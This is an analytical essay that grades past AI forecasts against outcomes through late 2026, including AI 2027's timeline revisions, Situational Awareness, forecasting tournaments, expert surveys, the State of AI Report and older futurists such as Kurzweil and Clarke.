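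### How the authors changed their own dates

The pace multiplier of 0.65 also gives a crude new forecast. In the scenario, the jump to superintelligence runs from January to December 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which moves the jump to between late 2027 and mid-2029. This assumes that the multiplier stays the same, but the authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. After adjusting for that, they put the jump between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

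Their personal forecasts shifted to later dates throughout 2025, then to earlier dates in 2026. The table combines the history in the AI Futures Project's January post with two later updates. "Automated coder" means an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
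|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Lifland moved his date later partly because of METR's trial and partly because he and his colleagues had corrected mistakes in their forecasting model. The reversal in early 2026 came from faster progress in coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's estimate and 4.5 in Lifland's. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. No measurement required this second change, which he made on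 judgment because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

In August the authors added a simpler calculation. If AI makes programmers u times as fast, they assume that u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need u = 20:

months needed = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That points to May 2028. Their full model also lets AI speed up its own development, so it gives earlier dates. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that methods based on time horizons, programming speed and revenue gave almost the same answer. But he had guessed the inputs to all of them, and the authors conceded that they might have unconsciously favoured what they already believed.

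Within three months, the model had underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this measure five months ahead of AI 2027. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

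This reverses the direction of the scenario's worst technical error, but the evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2. The estimate also covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026). If the estimate holds up, the original April 2025 forecast was closer to the truth than the revisions made over the following nine months.

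### Situational Awareness: computing power and spending

Aschenbrenner built his forecast from growth rates. He expected the computing power used to train leading models to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of about 3.2, and training methods to become more efficient at the same rate. Multiplied together, these give:

10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10 times as much effective compute each year

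He then added gains from "unhobbling", his term for getting more out of a trained model by letting it reason at length, use tools or act as an agent.

The tenfold rate has held up well, since it is close to the growth found in the Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's model. Aschenbrenner, writing three or four years after Cotra and Kokotajlo, was also nearly right about training methods, which they had underestimated. Individual models deviated from his trend, with rough estimates by mid-2025 putting xAI's Grok 3 at about twice the computing power he projected and Claude Opus 4 at a little over half.

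He also forecast that the largest training cluster would draw a gigawatt of power by 2026. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates the biggest site's capacity at 946 megawatts. He was about right on size, though a site that large may run many jobs at once rather than train one model.

His forecasts of total spending were too low. He put worldwide AI investment at about $150 billion in 2024 and $500 billion in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone plan about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to company figures in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026). Some of that is unrelated to AI, but his 2026 forecast would still be too low unless more than $240 billion of it, almost a third, went to other things, even without counting spending by other companies and countries.

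Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the dated forecasts in *Situational Awareness* in May 2026 and found that eight about technology and infrastructure had come true and eight others, mostly about politics, had failed. One successful forecast was that companies would next improve models by letting them compute for longer before answering. Another was that electricity, more than chips, would limit construction in the United States, though this looks less secure now that memory chips are so scarce. The failed forecasts include government actions such as Congress providing trillions of dollars. Aschenbrenner expected some of these actions in 2027 or 2028, so it may be too early to judge those forecasts.

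### The $100 billion forecast

Aschenbrenner noted that OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. He suggested that if it kept doubling every six months, a large technology company could reach $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026.

The date was slightly early even on his own trend. Growing from $2 billion to $100 billion takes log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 doublings, which at six months each is 34 months and gives a date of December 2026. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026) puts the company's revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. That is half the trend figure because revenue doubled about every seven months instead of every six (a pace multiplier of roughly 0.85), and this small difference compounded over almost three years.

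The forecast was therefore too high for a single company. Anthropic's $65 billion in September also fell short. The AI revenue of Microsoft or Google is harder to estimate, because they sell much of it inside cloud and office software. For the industry, however, the forecast was almost exactly right. Todd counts a combined $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, October 2026) casts some doubt on totals that use the higher figures for OpenAI, but even with OpenAI at $50 billion, the two companies had combined annualized revenue of about $115 billion by the end of September.

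How accurate this forecast looks also depends on when it is checked. In March 2026, the most generous estimates of AI revenue were around $60 billion, and the forecast looked like one of the essay's clearest misses. Four months later, the industry's revenue had reached $100 billion.

### Would open models fade?

Companies that release an "open" model let anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Aschenbrenner expected these models to fall behind because leading American companies would stop publishing their best methods, which would give them a lasting advantage. This was important to his argument that the US government should help protect those methods from China.

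Open models haven't faded. Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October 2026 (*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, The Next Web, October 2026), and Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85% but cost ten times as much (*Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, The Rundown AI, December 2026). Many customers would accept the lower completion rate for the lower price.

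The best models are still closed, however, and it is hard to say how far behind the others are. AI 2027 has China's best models about six months behind in mid-2026. The August update puts the gap at about four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* points out that Anthropic had announced its Mythos Preview model in April, so a four-month gap would mean that China had something comparable by August, and it didn't seem to. Chinese companies may do better on benchmarks than in difficult practical work.

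Aschenbrenner was therefore right that the leaders would stay ahead, but he underestimated open models and wrongly expected everyone else to fall far behind. The mistake is serious for his policy argument because secrecy preserves a lead for only months if a competitor can publish something similar within a year. Those months could still be decisive if AI is about to start improving itself quickly, as he expected.

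### Did they make the same mistakes as the 2021 scenario?

The three works' technology forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. The 2021 scenario mostly underestimated progress. AI 2027 overestimated coding scores and the research speed-up for 2025, but may have underestimated the speed-up for late 2026. Situational Awareness was close on computing power and methods.

The commercial errors are more alike. Kokotajlo's 2021 figure for chatbot users, AI 2027's figure for 2026 revenue and Aschenbrenner's figure for investment were all too low. The main exception is Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast for a single company. The 2021 overestimate of new chip factories is consistent with this pattern, because companies can sign contracts and collect subscriptions much faster than they can build factories. Each work also overestimated a different political effect: propaganda in 2021, public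 concern in AI 2027 and, so far, government action in *Situational Awareness*.

The three works aren't independent. Kokotajlo wrote one and led another. He and Aschenbrenner, who wrote the third, worked at OpenAI at the same time, so they had seen much of the same private evidence about how quickly models were improving. By 2025, Kokotajlo also knew where his first scenario had been too slow, and his coding forecasts that year may have been too fast partly because he was correcting for that error.

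The forecasters and their graders also overlap. The AI 2027 team produced the most detailed scores for its own scenario, and although it was hard on itself, it also chose the categories and later decided which predictions to drop. Many outside graders first read these forecasts on the same few forums where the forecasters write and reply to comments. Some readers can also affect the outcome. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund named after his essay, and investors who believe a forecast of enormous spending on AI can help make it come true. Expecting a coding score to rise doesn't make it rise, so the spending forecasts are somewhat weaker evidence of foresight than the technical ones.

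## Surveys, tournaments and yearly prediction lists

In surveys and tournaments, hundreds of people, most of whom have never met, answer the same questions, whereas the three scenarios came from a small circle of writers.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts worked in teams and could revise their forecasts as they argued. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written arguments. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side changed its views much over four months of discussion.

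By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the outcome on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
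| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, and the superforecasters did so by more. If each row were a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score (lower is better) would be about 0.82 for the superforecasters and about 0.58 for the experts, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

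The experts' lead over the superforecasters may reflect the answers of very few people. According to Hadshar, only five to nine AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive. If similarly few answered the benchmark questions, one or two optimists could have noticeably raised the experts' figures.

The olympiad result also involved some luck. Models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything it had solved. With a harder set, AI might have missed gold that year. Even so, the medal depended on a single problem, and a forecast of 2.3% implied that the result wouldn't be close.

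Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. One reason may be that the experts also expected faster change in fields other than AI, where it didn't happen. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, 32 times too high, and the experts' was 0.60 million, 60 times too high. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. These forecasts are evidence against the idea that people generally underestimate how fast industry builds, although carbon capture has far fewer paying customers than AI.

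Two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores were the exception, since assuming no change would have predicted them poorly. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical forecast, but it didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

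Forecasters' accuracy on these questions is little help in deciding whom to believe on longer-range ones. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100. Some of the long-range answers are also inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median was a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second period includes the first, so its probability can't be lower. Only the first question used the label "transformative AI" for such growth, which seems to have changed people's answers.

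### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Most of the tournament's participants doubted that AI would advance quickly, but most of the 421 people who answered the website AI Digest's survey about 2025 expected it to. The survey's respondents came largely from the site's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience with AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly, for example in human extinction.

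| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result for 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | slight underestimate |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | overestimate |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | underestimate |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | underestimate |
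| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | slight underestimate |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | underestimate |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | overestimate |

Two starting values changed while the survey was open, because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3. The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, and two were almost exact. Some respondents expected companies not to publish high scores on Cybench, because those scores might suggest that their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench, some expected companies to train specifically for the test, because they liked to advertise their results. Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but weren't significantly more or less accurate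 overall.

One possible explanation for the largest error in dollars is that respondents forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of annualized revenue in December, which is higher when sales are growing. But of the 33 who gave their reasons, nine clearly used the right measure and only two clearly used the wrong one.

A better explanation is that the survey's starting figure was out of date. It included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 16 ÷ 4.7, or 3.4-fold. From the later starting point, the same growth gives:

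6.4 × 3.4 ≈ $21.8 billion

On this estimate, the old figure accounts for about $6 billion of the $14 billion error. Adding xAI's revenue at the end of 2024 would raise the $6 billion slightly. The remaining $8 billion or so came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose about 4.8-fold in the year, while many of the respondents who explained their forecasts had assumed that a trend of two- or threefold growth would continue.

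Cotra's answer shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. She came third in the survey but forecast revenue of only $17 billion. In her review, she first thought she had misread the question, since the companies' total revenue for 2025 came very close to $17 billion. She then realized that she had probably multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected, in which case she did misread the question, but this didn't affect her forecast.

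Respondents erred the other way on public concern, where their median forecast was too high. The official result, an average of several months of Gallup polling, was 0.625%. Cotra gives 1% for December, which is also below the forecast.

The poll hardly shows whether concern rose, because in a sample of 1,000 people an increase from 0.45% to 0.625% is about two more people. But a result of 2% would have been 20 people, so the overestimate is clear enough.

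It is less clear why respondents' forecasts were too high. A few forecast more than 5% because they expected AI to visibly threaten jobs or safety within the year. Epoch AI suspects that most others chose a round number like 1% or 2% to mean "more, but still not many." When the true figure is below 1%, rounding this way can by itself make a forecast two or three times too high. Epoch AI also considers whether people who work on a technology overrate its importance to everyone else. The respondents were unusually worried about AI, so they may have expected the public to come to share their concern.

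The question also misses people who are quite worried about AI but name something else, such as the cost of living, as the top problem. Cotra would have preferred to know where AI typically ranks among people's concerns, but knew of no regular poll that measures this. So although the respondents overestimated how many people would put technology first, they may not have overestimated how many would worry about it.

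They underestimated at least one effect outside the laboratory. Many doubted that chatbots could give a beginner meaningful help in making a biological or chemical weapon, but by the end of the year OpenAI's GPT-5.2 apparently could. This is the main reason they underestimated one of the company's danger ratings.

### The LEAP panel

AI Digest readers aren't typical of experts. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, began a broader survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will question the same people regularly until 2028. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The four groups of experts gave similar answers, and the economists were no more skeptical than the computer scientists.

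Most LEAP questions are about 2030 or later, but AI has already reached several of the levels that panelists expected years from now.

| Subject | What experts forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 23% of experts expected AI to have largely solved it by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | median of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
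| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time | median of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| AI gives substantial help in solving a Millennium Prize problem | median probability of 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |

All of these are underestimates or on course to be. The programming result is the weakest evidence, because the test had only 15 hard problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than the earlier models combined.

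The task-length question shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. Panelists answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The longest recorded time was 1.5 hours until May 8, when METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), that was already above the public's median forecast for December and close to the other groups' medians.

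In 2022 the superforecasters expected less of AI than the experts did, but by May 2026 this had partly reversed. The superforecasters' median date for AI that can reliably do eight-hour programming tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. On a ten-level scale of how important AI will be by 2040, superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 in nine months, and experts raised theirs by 0.20. Both groups still gave much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Among those who expected a majority of the panel to agree this century that AGI exists, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

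The institute initially reported that LEAP's experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. This was misleading, because it had asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fit best. The institute corrected its report after forum readers objected that an expected share of votes isn't a probability, since a candidate who expects 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win.

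### Superforecasters, experts, the public and company leaders

In October 2026 Todd compared LEAP's forecasts, his own and those of company leaders with what had happened over 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but had also underestimated it. In his view, company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated progress, and only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

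Todd's verdict is generous to some of the leaders. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. That was a large overestimate. A year later, Cotra was fairly sure that no AI could yet organize a child's birthday party for 20 guests. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, which could still come true. Leaders also make many loosely worded predictions, so Todd's verdict depends on which ones a reader remembers.

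Todd's record is easier to check because he joined LEAP and gave numbers. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecasts were too low partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether the new pace would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realized that doubling a low score from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as doubling it from 2% to 4%.

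Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none. They slightly underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd counts $100 billion by July. This comparison needs more care because the September news reports that put OpenAI at $70 billion counted sales through partners in full. Axios reported that the figure was about $50 billion without that adjustment.

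The table compares the forecast with revenue in September 2026, counted three ways. Nobody has published Anthropic's revenue on OpenAI's usual basis, so the last row assumes it would shrink in the same proportion as OpenAI's.

| Sales through partners | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in full for both | $70 billion | $65 billion | $135 billion |
| Counted in full for Anthropic only | $50 billion | $65 billion | $115 billion |
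| Counted in part for both | $50 billion | about $46 billion | about $96 billion |

The superforecasters' $90 billion was too low in every row, with three months still to go, though only slightly in the last row. The July date is less certain than the conclusion that the forecast was too low. The AI Digest result also holds. OpenAI earned about $20 billion of the $30.4 billion for 2025, and reducing the rest in the same way would still leave a total of more than $27 billion, far above the forecast of $16 billion.

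The restatement counts more against the highest forecast. Todd's median for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI was still at about $50 billion in late November, so Anthropic and any others would need about $175 billion between them to reach that. Cotra, whose 2025 forecast had missed badly, forecast $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026, which is within the table's range. Not all forecasters underestimate revenue, and those who had just seen a year of very fast growth were less likely to.

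Her other forecast for 2026 that can already be checked was too low. She expected the top score on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks to rise from 154 to 169. It reached 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, November 2026).

### The AI Impacts surveys

So far, nearly all the errors about capability have been underestimates. Katja Grace's 2016 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences at first seemed an exception. When *Asterisk* checked the answers in 2023, it found six forecasts too early and six too late. The researchers had even predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

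The errors depended on the kind of task. AI wrote simple Python programs, transcribed speech in different accents and answered open-ended questions four or five years sooner than researchers surveyed in 2016 expected. But it had not yet folded laundry or provided telephone banking, even though the expected dates had passed. It had also not beaten the best players of the mobile game Angry Birds, which the researchers had been 90% sure it would do by then.

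Grace's group, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording, and the researchers did much worse. Nine milestones came sooner than they expected and none came later. AI had passed some of them before the survey began. For example, the program Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected these to take four to ten years.

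*Asterisk* suggests that many researchers pick a number of years that sounds right, such as six for something fairly hard, instead of estimating a date, and would pick the same number whenever someone asked. This habit happened to produce good forecasts in 2016 but bad ones in 2022. The evidence partly supports this explanation. Over the six years between surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if researchers had always picked the same number.

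The wording of the question also had a large effect. In 2016 the median researcher expected machines to be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When Grace asked about every *occupation* instead, the answer was 2138. A forecast that gets the year right may therefore owe a good deal to luck, since rephrasing the question can move the answer by 77 years.

In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054, roughly 30 years after the survey, which is how far away forecasters have long joked that people always place advanced AI. OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast.

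This also changes the assessment of the 2016 survey. Its respondents expected AI to start proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. In the original 2023 check, that date was too distant to count for or against them. It now turns out to be about 40 years too late, a far larger error than any found in that check.

### The State of AI Report's 69 predictions

Surveys ask about very few political events. The State of AI Report's yearly list of about ten predictions covers many subjects, including government. Sorting all the verdicts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) by category gives these totals:

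| Category | Predictions | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 64% |
| Industry | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 68% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 43% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| All others | 14 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 57% |

Policy predictions failed outright less often than industry predictions (one in seven against three in eleven), but more of them were only half right, so the two scores are nearly the same. The State of AI Report (2026) concluded from its own analysis of the first 59 predictions that it was better at predicting technology and the companies that build it than governments and dealmakers. This conclusion holds for geopolitics, but much less for policy.

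The policy and geopolitics categories also include predictions that weren't about governments. One correct policy prediction was about AI companies changing how they collect data, and one correct geopolitics prediction was about a Chinese laboratory's research. Across all categories, nine predictions said that a government, politician, court or international body would take some action within the year. Only one came fully true, when American and British regulators investigated Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. Four were partly right and four failed, and all eight predicted more action than occurred. For example, the report predicted in 2022 that an elected politician would support regulating AI laboratories the way biosafety laboratories are regulated, and found none who had.

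One fully correct prediction in nine is much worse than the seven in eleven for industry. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction only about one time in 40. But the nine were chosen after the verdicts were known, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The report's predictions of official inaction were more accurate. It was right that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary promises, and partly right that Europe would apply its AI law leniently.

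The overestimates in politics should be compared with those in other areas, because the format encourages them. Nearly every prediction says that something notable will happen within 12 months, so a failed prediction is usually an overestimate. The business predictions show the same tendency. The report predicted that the chip-equipment maker ASML would be worth $500 billion in 2022, about three times its actual value, and that a training run would cost over $1 billion by 2024. Its clearest underestimate was about humanoid robots. It predicted that investment in them would tail off, but investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion in 2025. A list like this also can't show how often events surprised its writers in areas where they predicted nothing.

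The grading is sometimes generous. The list included a prediction that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of a major chart, and this was graded as correct partly because one reached number 27 in Germany. The list's stated policy is never to edit a prediction after publication. However, its scorecard notes that the wording of a prediction about a large AI company acquiring a chip company was later changed to "acquires or builds," and that prediction was also graded as correct.

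The State of AI Report says its wrong predictions usually erred on timing, not direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an open part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That didn't happen by 2019, but chips were at the center of American export controls by 2022, about three years later than predicted. Kokotajlo expected much the same policy two years later than it came.

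## Forecasts made before 2020: futurists, driverless cars, radiology and jobs

Most of the forecasts covered so far are less than ten years old and were made during a boom in one technology. If older forecasts contain the same errors, the boom alone can't explain the errors.

### Ray Kurzweil

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and several later years. He expected computing power per dollar to keep growing exponentially, and he expected progress in any field based on information, including medicine, to speed up with it.

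In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 forecasts for 2009, marking 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. He interpreted the forecasts generously. He counted the forecast that people would commonly wear personal computers in their clothing and jewelry as true, partly because people wore iPods on their sleeves. He also gave himself credit for some technologies that were still a few years away, arguing that he had forecast decades and not exact years.

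Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, wasn't satisfied with the ratings he found online. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide." Volunteers on the website Youtopia rated them separately. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. The software engineer Dan Luu graded a different list of forecasts, taken from Wikipedia, in a 2022 review of well-known futurists.

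| Grader | Year forecast | Statements | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 66% |
| Luu | various | 59 | 7% | 93% |

Luu graded more strictly than the others and gave no credit for near misses. Luu also objected to the usual reading of Armstrong's results, which pools all the verdicts. When Luu instead averaged the verdicts on each 2019 statement, only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to 1, or "true."

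But that test is very demanding. If eight of ten volunteers call a statement true and two call it false, it averages 1.8 and rounds to "weakly true." By the same test, only 32 statements (30%) were clearly false, although about half of all individual verdicts were "false." Luu also complained that volunteers had skipped statements. This matters little for the 2019 predictions, because the average volunteer rated 91 of the 105. It matters more for the 2009 predictions, which received only about three verdicts per statement. Kurzweil's record for 2019 was poor, but probably better than 3% or 7% suggests.

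Most of Kurzweil's clear misses were overestimates. The volunteers unanimously judged five of the 2019 statements false, all of them about virtual reality or lifelike projections of people. A commenter on Armstrong's first report thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. For example, Kurzweil was right that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019, but he also expected manufacturers to build chips from carbon nanotubes.

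The two 2019 statements with the best ratings were that the human underclass would still be an issue and that privacy would still be a major political and social issue. Both were forecasts that an existing social problem would continue, so a forecaster can do well on social questions by expecting little change.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who, unlike Kurzweil, were famous for something other than their forecasts. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes asking Arb, whose method Kokotajlo's grader later borrowed, to score the nonfiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of their published nonfiction, and paid contractors to score the hundreds of forecasts it found.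 Most forecasts had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. Karnofsky counted only forecasts that looked at least 30 years ahead.

Arb also separated forecasts about what technology could do from forecasts about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives figures for all forecasts and for the technology forecasts alone, and subtracting the second from the first gives the figures for forecasts about interaction with the economy or culture. The table leaves out ambiguous results and near misses.

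| Writer | Technology: right | Technology: wrong | Share right | Economy and culture: right | Economy and culture: wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 | 4 | 73% | 12 | 25 | 32% |
| Clarke | 85 | 82 | 51% | 44 | 66 | 40% |
| Heinlein | 14 | 20 | 41% | 5 | 21 | 19% |
| Total | 110 | 106 | 51% | 61 | 112 | 35% |

All three did better on technology than on its effects. Kokotajlo's grader had a similar impression of the 2021 scenario, but formed it quickly, so these scores are better evidence. They don't record whether a wrong forecast predicted too much change or too little, so they can't show that the writers expected too much social change. The "Economy and culture" category also covers much more than politics.

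Clarke and Asimov sometimes overestimated what industry would build. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983, and he could imagine huge fusion-powered factories extracting metals from seawater before 2000. Asimov expected that ground vehicles in 2014 would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

Karnofsky called the overall record "fine." He considered Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad, since only 1 of Heinlein's 17 difficult forecasts with a clear result was right. Luu disagreed, arguing that near misses should count as wrong. If every near miss and ambiguous result is counted as wrong, the share of correct forecasts falls to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Luu also found that Arb had given full marks to statements that no outcome could refute, such as a passage saying people "may well" use computers to foster creativity.

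They disagree partly because no one knows what score an ordinary informed person would have earned. The same problem affects *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that listed 100 likely innovations. Judges later rated about 45% of its forecasts as accurate, but Open Philanthropy points out that nobody had asked other experts at the time about the same list. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy read the book's authors as being 90–95% confident. At 90% confidence, a 45% success rate gives a Brier score of:

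0.45 × 0.10² + 0.55 × 0.90² = 0.45

Assigning 50% to every prediction would have scored 0.25. As Karnofsky says, a forecaster can have interesting ideas that often come true and still be badly overconfident.

Karnofsky argued that if writers guessing casually could get almost half their forecasts right, forecasts of advanced AI by researchers who had spent thousands of hours on the question deserved to be taken seriously. Luu replied that the extra work didn't help if the main inputs were still guesses, such as the growth in computing power per dollar assumed in Cotra's model. Luu was right that the inputs were unreliable, but the largest error was in another input, training efficiency, and it made the forecast too slow.

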